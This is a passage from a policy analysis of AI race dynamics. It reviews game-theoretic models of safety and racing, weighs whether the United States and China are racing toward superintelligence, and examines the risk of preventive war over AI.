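They illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would probably have made the Americans less anxious. The launch of Sputnik, which the whole world could observe, had the opposite effect. It revealed a close race and led Eisenhower to prioritise a satellite programme he had been content to let run slowly.

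These cases make both effects believable, but they don't test the model. They were chosen as illustrations, and a country that builds missiles faster doesn't necessarily build them less safely.

For AI, the answer depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. If developers could reliably predict what a given amount of compute and effort would produce, a small advantage would greatly improve the chance of winning, and close rivals would be safer not knowing how close they were. If success still depended on a discovery that anyone might make, openness would be safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology gets nearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it spent far more to speed it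 up. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so the better estimates don't fully explain the increased spending.

The kind of information rivals have also matters. The models so far deal with information about how capable a rival is. A government might also want to know whether its rival is keeping a promise to be careful, and more of that information generally helps. Verification, the means of checking compliance, could therefore make both sides safer even where publishing test scores would make them more reckless. In practice, the two kinds of information could be hard to separate, because inspectors who confirm that a laboratory is following its safety rules may also learn how far ahead it is.

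Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's mistakes matter, for example because both states test dangerous systems during the race. Each state's care then provides only part of the overall safety, so both take less care. Suppose that neither state knows its own capability, that enmity is 1 and that both contribute equally to overall safety. Any safety level that was below 1 when only the winner's care counted would then fall by half. The case where both states' mistakes matter seems closer to the situation with AI, since a country could lose control of a system before winning.

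### Is a close race the most dangerous?

In the Armstrong model, a tie is the worst position, because a leader with no advantage takes no safety precautions. The preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different conclusion by letting the rivals wait and learn.

In the model, each of two states has one of three levels of technical knowledge and may advance to the next level in each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying the most powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher chance of disaster. A state at the top level has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

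If enmity is high and the follower's cruder technology has a decent chance of working, the follower gambles on it. Once the follower catches up, it can get the same performance with less risk, so it becomes more careful, and a tie is safer than a gap. If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is too poor to be worth trying, the follower waits, and the risk rises when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous follower to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by taking a shortcut.

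In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and can't postpone the decision, while states in Stafford's model can wait until they know more. So the danger of a close AI race depends partly on whether developers would learn much about controlling their systems by waiting a few months. If they wouldn't, catching up would not make the follower any more careful.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the leader is one level ahead. If deploying at the limit of a state's knowledge carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states hold off while the gap lasts. Below about 17%, both deploy at their limit at every stage. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because the states would start taking a risk they had been avoiding. Further reductions in the risk of each attempt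 would lower the overall risk. At high enmity, states are more likely to be using the most dangerous version already, so making it safer is more likely to help.

Other countries could in principle make such a race safer by helping the follower catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. Stafford and colleagues don't recommend this as a general policy and think reducing enmity may work better. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain where the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement when each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it.

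### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Much of the policy argument is about a simpler choice between racing and holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both held back. In a trust dilemma, which game theorists often call a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will, but races if it expects the other to race.

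The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contrasts building nuclear weapons with using them. Suppose that building them costs a country 1, and that a country that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. Building is then always the better choice, because the country gains 1 if its rival has none and loses 1 instead of 2 if its rival is building too. Reassurance about the rival's plans would therefore not stop it from building. Once both are armed, each would prefer that nobody launched but might launch if it thought the other was about to, so reassurance can prevent a launch.

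Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how the same race could be either game. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. Being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the danger of rushing. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than a half. Each has an even chance if they make the same choice. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

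$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, it is a coordination game with the structure of a trust dilemma. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so that the left-hand side is 2:

| Choices | Payoffs if the shared cost is 1 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop normally | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
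| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

With a cost of 1, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. With a cost of 3, it does better by developing normally if its rival does too, since accelerating alone would give it 5 instead of 6. But if its rival accelerates, it does better by accelerating as well, which gives it 3 instead of 1.

The last result holds in this model however large the cost, which seems too pessimistic. It depends on the assumption that one country's acceleration causes all the danger, so a second country that joins in improves its own chance of winning without adding to the risk. If two reckless projects were more dangerous than one, a country might prefer to be careful even while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game.

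They also study a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. With a shared cost of 1, the example above is a prisoner's dilemma, and accelerating alone adds 1 to the expected payoff when AGI arrives. If each country has to stick to one strategy and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as normal development earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 1. If countries can change strategy, each can also threaten to accelerate permanently once the other does, but the threat deters less when little time is left to carry it out. Restraint is therefore easier to maintain when AGI seems far away, which is also when governments are least likely to think they need an agreement.

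Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repetition. In his basic model of the United States and China, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both choose to sabotage each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that doesn't do what its makers want. Repetition can therefore support cooperation, depending on what the countries gain and lose in each round.

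### When would both sides pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Its model has two states and four variables:

- **The capability gap** is how far the leader is ahead.
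- **The winner's advantage** runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence** is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with a benefit of 1 from winning safely.
- **Technological uncertainty** is supposed to measure doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas, however, one side always wins, so it really measures how much luck affects who does.

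Each state in the model either pauses or races. Pausing means developing more slowly with maximum safety, so a state that pauses can still win, and there is no risk of catastrophe if it does. Racing gives a state a better chance of winning, but a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but in a survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%.

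Roussel and colleagues describe four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both would pause if each were confident that the other would, but mutual racing is stable too. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races in the hope of overtaking. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Their formulas give the following results when the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part (an uncertainty of 0.1):

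| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the benefit of winning safely | States equally capable | One state ahead by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Preemption | Subversion |
| 1.6 to 3.9 | Trust | Subversion |
| 3.9 to 8.9 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| Above 8.9 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A moratorium is stable when neither state could gain by racing while the other paused. The follower is harder to keep in a moratorium because a leader that pauses will probably win anyway, so the required cost rises from 1.6 to 3.9 when one state is ahead. A lead can therefore make a moratorium harder to agree on, but it can also make one less urgent because the race is less dangerous. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the leader still wins 82% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is about 3%, compared with 15% when both race.

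A smaller winner's advantage and more luck make pausing easier. For equally capable states, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the required cost from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of the assumed 15%, the required cost would rise to about 2.9.

Roussel and colleagues' model differs from the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues mainly in that pausing is rational even if the rival races, provided the potential harm is great enough. Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions affect the risk, so a country that pauses removes the risk in every case where it still wins, whereas in the RAND model it would remove none.

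### From the models to real governments

Even the upper threshold of about nine seems low. Most people would presumably say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning a technological competition is good. If governments agreed and accepted the 15% risk estimate, the model implies they would already want to pause. But Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is currently limited. This may be because leaders think the risk is much lower, because they expect any catastrophe to come after they leave office, or because the model leaves out something that matters to them.

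Leaders act on the risk they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived risk is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which had more than 30,000 signatories, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but weaker evidence about what a president or a general secretary would give up. Governments can sign a declaration or set up a safety institute without slowing down their own companies, which a moratorium would require.

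Two governments may also look at the same evidence and disagree about the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides assess the risk the same way, but note that different perceptions would change their choices. If one country thinks it is in a trust dilemma and the other thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, the first may hold back but the second will not. Reassurance from the cautious country would not help, because the other would want to race even if it believed the reassurance.

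Rivals' willingness to cut corners also depends on how large they believe the winner's advantage will be. These models take that advantage as given, but the case for complete dominance depends on several uncertain conditions, including a way to defeat the loser's nuclear deterrent. A government that expected its deterrent to survive would have less reason to cut corners. Politicians who say that the winner will control the world therefore make the race more dangerous if their rivals believe them, whether or not the claim is true.

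Treating a state as a single player hides other incentives. Roussel and colleagues mention the American presidential election every four years, which rewards policies that show results quickly. Companies also compete within each country, and one might cut corners to beat a domestic rival even if the two governments trusted each other completely. However, a government can regulate its own companies but not the other government.

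The models also assume that cutting corners on safety makes a country faster. Abraham and colleagues point out that hasty development could cause small accidents, and that the public reaction could slow the country down. The country would then lose some of the lead it was trying to gain.

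## Are the United States and China racing to build superintelligence?

Models of an AI race start with two players who both want to finish first. American politicians often describe the United States and China this way, but they use the word "race" for at least three contests. A government would try to win each of them differently:

| What the countries compete for | What a government would do to win |
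|---|---|
| Commercial and industrial advantage | Help businesses adopt AI, speed up the building of data centres, and sell its companies' products abroad |
| Military uses of existing AI | Buy drones, targeting software and cyber tools, and train its forces to use them |
| Superintelligence | Concentrate chips and researchers in a few projects, keep their results secret, and deny chips to its rivals |

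The contests overlap, since better chips help with all three, but export policy can help tell them apart. As AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains, a government preparing for a war fought with AI weapons would guard its best systems closely, even from third countries that might leak them. A government that saw AI as more like oil than nuclear weapons would care about economic supremacy and have more reason to sell.

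### American policy

American policy came closest to a race for superintelligence under President Biden. In October 2022, his administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The United States has also worked to cut China off from extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology that prints the finest circuits on chips. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) calls this the most potent American move.

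*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, traces the thinking behind the chip controls. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, key officials became more concerned about AGI. Many people in Washington came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. That belief is an obvious reason to keep chips from China.

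President Trump has talked about the race more loudly but has defined winning differently. His administration's *AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. In the preamble, which Computer Weekly quotes, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. The same day, he signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI.

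None of this amounts to a state project to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, found that the proposal for an American Manhattan Project had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. They thought most American politicians simply wanted to keep a general technological lead over China. The Action Plan is consistent with that aim.

Chip policy has since moved towards selling. By October 2025, Phenomenal World (2025) was describing a shift from denying chips to exporting the whole "American AI technology stack" of chips, data storage and models. In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip though not its newest. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. David Sacks, then the White House's lead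 adviser on AI, argued that such sales help the United States compete, because it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. That argument makes sense in a long contest for markets, but much less sense if a few months' lead could decide who dominates the world.

However, the administration has not given up on controls. On November 16, 2026, Amar Ujala's *ट्रंप का नया दांव* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported a plan to name more than two dozen companies "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies could get faster export licences and government help selling abroad. The Commerce Department was also preparing new rules against smuggling advanced chips into China.

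Trump's own statements during 2026 are mostly about staying ahead:

- **July:** IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026) reported on July 24 that he had declared the United States well ahead and called for more energy infrastructure to keep it there.
- **September 13:** A day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks.
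- **November 19:** At a summit in Shenzhen, he called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence" and opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, while adding that its "bad elements" needed careful management.

In the November statement, Trump was boasting about the AI that American companies already have, not announcing that superintelligence exists. As Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) points out, "super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Trump's advisers also disagree about what is coming. Transformer quotes one, Sriram Krishnan, dismissing the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction.

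American companies are openly racing. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times described OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as trying to be the first to build AGI. A government that refuses to slow them down because of China may face much the same risks as one that planned a race, even if it only meant to protect an industry.

### What China says and does

The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030, which is when American fears of losing a race began. Its more recent plans are mostly about using AI. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is its most comprehensive AI strategy. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI across industries to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore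 development paths" for AGI, but the phrase is cautious. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide usefulness more than a single breakthrough.

Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe in "no single race, but multiple races", including in manufacturing and humanoid robots. The Chinese government's actions fit this view. A serious state effort to build AGI by the American method would require centralising computing power, and the publication Transformer found no concerted move to do so.

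The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025, and that September he described it as only a step towards superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence.

These companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In May 2026, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, put OpenAI's value at nearly $800 billion and that of leading listed Chinese AI companies at $20 billion. That comparison leaves out large groups such as Alibaba, which can fund AI research from their other businesses. State-backed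 money is also available, including 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI and robotics that the Bank of China announced in early 2025.

China also has fewer advanced chips, though it is developing substitutes. In May 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an article describing Huawei's Ascend 910C as comparable to top American chips. Comments from Chinese laboratories suggest that this was too generous, or at least that Huawei could not make enough 910Cs. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said in May 2026 that leaders of top Chinese laboratories had been complaining for months about a shortage of computing power. Some had said they might never catch up.

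Chinese officials have moved from indifference about AI safety towards calls for cooperation, but not for a slowdown. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. In July 2026, President Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These proposals would spread AI more widely, not pause it.

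### The military contest

The United States and China are competing over military uses of existing AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had called in 2021 for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Chinese government said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

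Those totals are hard to compare because both armed forces buy AI as part of larger weapons programmes and China publishes much less about its budget. Alexandr Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, but he was then head of Scale AI, a military contractor that stood to gain if Congress believed him.

Neither military budget is evidence of a race to superintelligence. The Pentagon's request for 2024 was tiny compared with the cost of building the most advanced AI, as American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres by 2026. If the American government wanted a superintelligence for military purposes, it would most likely get it from one of these companies.

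### Who tells the story of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race between the two countries to build superintelligence is largely a fiction. In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost everyone who describes this one is American or has American ties. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

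In April 2026, he and three co-authors, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, published a paper on how technology companies spread the story. The Transformer article is based on it. The paper's examples begin in 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing ran a website, paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, claiming the bill would let China take the lead. When OpenAI sent the government its suggestions for the Action Plan in March 2025, it mentioned China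 more than 30 times and cited China to justify every proposal.

Companies have also used the idea of a race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's Amodei cites the danger of China getting powerful AI first as a reason for stricter export controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. This disagreement makes it hard to believe that the policies simply follow from the facts about China.

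Politicians of both parties have adopted the language of a race. At a Senate hearing on May 8, 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this framing has led the United States to sacrifice domestic regulation.

The paper's history shows that many people profit from the story and so have a motive to exaggerate it. That is a good reason to check it carefully, but it does not show that the story is false. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the danger. The Chinese government's actions are stronger evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, especially its failure to gather computing power into a central project.

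### Could the story make itself true?

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could be dangerous, as well as a race itself. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each holds back only if it expects the other to, a mistaken belief that the other is racing is enough to start a race. American officials who think China is racing tighten chip export controls and loosen regulation of American companies. Chinese officials see this as an attempt to hold their country back, so they put more effort into AI, which the Americans take as proof that they were right.

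Parts of this cycle are already visible. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's response as a "snowball effect", and warns that China may look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally view American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. In early 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States because they could be detained or pressed for secrets. When the Action Plan came out that July, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said its opening line made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules.

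But Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, and China still had no visible national project to build superintelligence by late 2026, so if talk of a race helps cause one, it does so slowly. Ó hÉigeartaigh could reply that talk of superintelligence and lasting dominance only became common in Washington after ChatGPT, so China has had much less time to respond to it.

He also describes how a race could develop even if not everyone believes in superintelligence. Some officials may want to build it first, while others consider it a fantasy but want to stay ahead in an important ordinary technology. Both groups would support some of the same measures, such as restricting a rival's access to chips, and the rival would see only the measures and have to guess at the motive.

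### Does China lack the will or the chips?

People who think China is racing, or soon will be, give less weight to its official plans. Sheehan says many people in Washington can't believe that China isn't focused on AGI, and wonder whether its interest in applications is a trick to hide a programme "in the mountains somewhere". A government that wanted superintelligence for military reasons would have little reason to say so. However, a project like America's would need huge numbers of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which would be hard to hide.

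Remler makes a more plausible case. He doubts that China is uninterested in AGI, and thinks it has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different strategy. He says many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair" by Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic revealed in spring 2026. On this view, China emphasizes applications out of necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI partly agrees. She says that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less capital.

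Sullivan had reason to be suspicious of China, but in May 2026 he still thought the Chinese took AGI less seriously than the Americans did. China's lack of giant data centres is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because some prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, believe that true AGI has to interact with the physical world. If they are right, or if the government believes them, China's investment in robots could be a route to AGI as well as an industrial policy.

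China could also stay close to the front without trying to lead. In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. It did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this. The Lowy Institute argues that if American laboratories achieved superintelligence, Chinese ones could probably follow closely. An American government worried about losing its lead would care how close they were, whatever Chinese leaders intended. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees one race between the two superpowers and another among companies, and thinks only money and physical limits constrain them.

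Whether China lacks the will or the chips to race matters a great deal for export controls. If it lacks the chips, selling it more could start a race that the controls have been preventing, but tighter controls could give it a motive if it lacks the will. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that Americans who favour racing commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did. The public record up to late 2026 doesn't rule that claim out, but it doesn't justify that much confidence.

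How China uses any extra chips would be better evidence of whether it is racing than its plans are. If the government spread them across factories, hospitals and many competing companies, that would fit its stated strategy. If it gave most of them to one or two laboratories, stopped those laboratories from releasing their models and restricted what their researchers could publish, it would be acting as if it were racing to build superintelligence.

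## Does the competition raise the risk of war?

Even if neither the United States nor China is racing to build superintelligence today, one of them could come to believe that the other was about to pull far ahead. It might then attack because it expected to be weaker later, which political scientists call a preventive attack. In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, the attacker thinks its enemy is about to strike. Competition over AI could also lead to war less deliberately, for example through a crisis in which each side misjudges the other's strength.

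### Why a shift in power can cause a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should usually prefer a bargain that reflects their relative strength. James Fearon showed in 1995 how such a bargain can fail when power is shifting, and Robert Powell generalised the argument in 2006. The rising side can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong it will do better by breaking the promise, and nobody can make it keep its word. The declining side knows this in advance, so it may prefer to fight before it loses its advantage. Historians often cite Germany in 1914, when some leaders wanted a war before Russia became too strong.

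Suppose that countries A and B both want something with a total value of 1 over time, such as influence over a region. A would win a war today with probability *p*₁, but B is growing stronger, and after the shift A would win with the lower probability *p*₂. A war costs A an amount *c*, and a share *δ* of the total value comes after the shift. The most B can do to keep the peace is to let A have everything until then. Afterwards, B will give A only as much as A could gain by fighting. A therefore attacks now if

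$$p_1 - c > (1-\delta) + \delta(p_2 - c)$$

If *p*₂ is smaller than *c*, A would not fight later, so B can take everything and the last term is zero.

Suppose A's chance of winning will fall from 70% to 20% a year from now, fighting a war reduces A's payoff by 0.1, and the coming year accounts for 5% of the total value. Attacking now is worth 0.6 to A. Peace is worth at most 0.05 plus 95% of 0.1, or about 0.15, so A attacks. If war reduces B's payoff by the same amount, B ends up with 0.2 on average, and would have preferred to give A 0.6 permanently and keep 0.4. But A can't trust that offer, because B could get 0.7 by fighting after the shift.

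The speed of the shift matters greatly. If A's chance fell by the same amount over 25 years, at two percentage points a year, B could offset each year's decline with concessions, and there would be no war. An intelligence explosion is worrying partly because it might compress a shift of that size into months.

Nuclear weapons make an attack less likely. In the one-year example, A attacks only if its losses from a war would be less than 0.65, and its losses from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of influence over a region. But if A expected B to destroy it as an independent state, A would have much more at stake, and the same losses would be smaller by comparison.

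### What would make leaders attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in a study for RAND. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- **The expected shift in power.** An attack is more likely if leaders expect AGI to change the balance greatly, quickly and for a long time. If AGI spread slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that was behind would have time to catch up.
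- **How well an attack would work.** If a rival's project depended on a few giant data centres, destroying them could delay it considerably. An attack would do much less if the rival had spare chips elsewhere and copies of its models.
- **What an attack would cost.** The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so even a limited strike could escalate disastrously.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A government has more reason to attack if it expects a war later anyway, or expects a stronger rival to make intolerable demands.

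Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes sense because a country that already has AGI has seen what it can do and may have new weapons that make an attack easier. A country without AGI would have to risk a war based on a forecast of what AGI could do.

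The second finding complicates the view of Americans who worry mainly about a Chinese attack on their data centres, because the United States is more likely to hold a monopoly first. The analyst Jacob Stokes has argued that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI, the American government should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, including before China reached AGI.

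The low estimate depends on what leaders believe. According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the country that builds it first will keep its lead. Rendall and colleagues think most policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. That complacency makes them less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to guard against loss of control.

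Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely. The problem is real, but keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor solution. They might then first learn about intelligence explosions when a rival's was visibly under way, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely at that point.

China would probably learn about an American superintelligence project before long. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China will follow American AI closely and that American projects are unlikely to be secure enough to prevent this. But given the scepticism about superintelligence in China, officials there could have accurate information about an American project and still not feel threatened by it.

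RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure on leaders to act especially strong, but might also discourage them from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure.

### What states did about nuclear programmes

The closest historical parallel is the spread of nuclear weapons. Several times, a state saw that a rival was about to gain a weapon that would change their relationship, and had to decide whether to attack first.

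| Programme | What outsiders did | What they had to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The United States did not attack | It had few atomic bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe |
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack and decided against it | An attack risked a wider war in Asia, and the Soviet Union would not join in |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | There was one main target, and Iraq was already at war with Iran |
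| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor | There was one main target, and Israel kept quiet so that Syria could avoid retaliating |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Iran could retaliate with missiles but had no nuclear weapons |

American leaders in the 1940s also misjudged how much time they had. In 1949 their intelligence agencies still thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

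The American debate over China's nuclear programme is the best evidence on the role of beliefs. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would transform world politics. In July 1963, he had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev about limiting China's programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one a month later. The programme had come closer to success since 1963, but American officials had become less convinced that a Chinese bomb would be decisive.

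These cases support Burdette and Demelash's low estimate, at least for the United States and China. The attackers struck countries without nuclear weapons and expected to survive any retaliation. However, there are only a few cases, and none involved a technology that leaders expected would neutralize their own nuclear deterrent.

A successful attack may not delay a rival for long either. Iraq turned to a secret programme to enrich uranium after it lost its Osirak reactor. An AI programme would probably be harder to set back than a nuclear one, because destroying a data centre would leave the rival with its researchers and probably its software.

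Rendall and colleagues add that an AI project looks harmless from outside, and they find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over one. But they also point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Data centres have already been attacked in wartime. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

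### What if nobody knows who is ahead?

Leaders can count a rival's missiles and bombers, at least roughly. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was stronger, so both might enter a war expecting to win. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, because if one side had already broken into the other's military networks, only the attacker would know.

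Governments can also misread each other's actions. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A single simulation can't show how often this would happen.

Two contributors to the Perry World House and RAND collection draw opposite conclusions about the pace of AI development. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows what anyone else can do. In her view, a faster and more open race could shorten that period and give governments a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the problem, because rivals in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel it had to strike first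 if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

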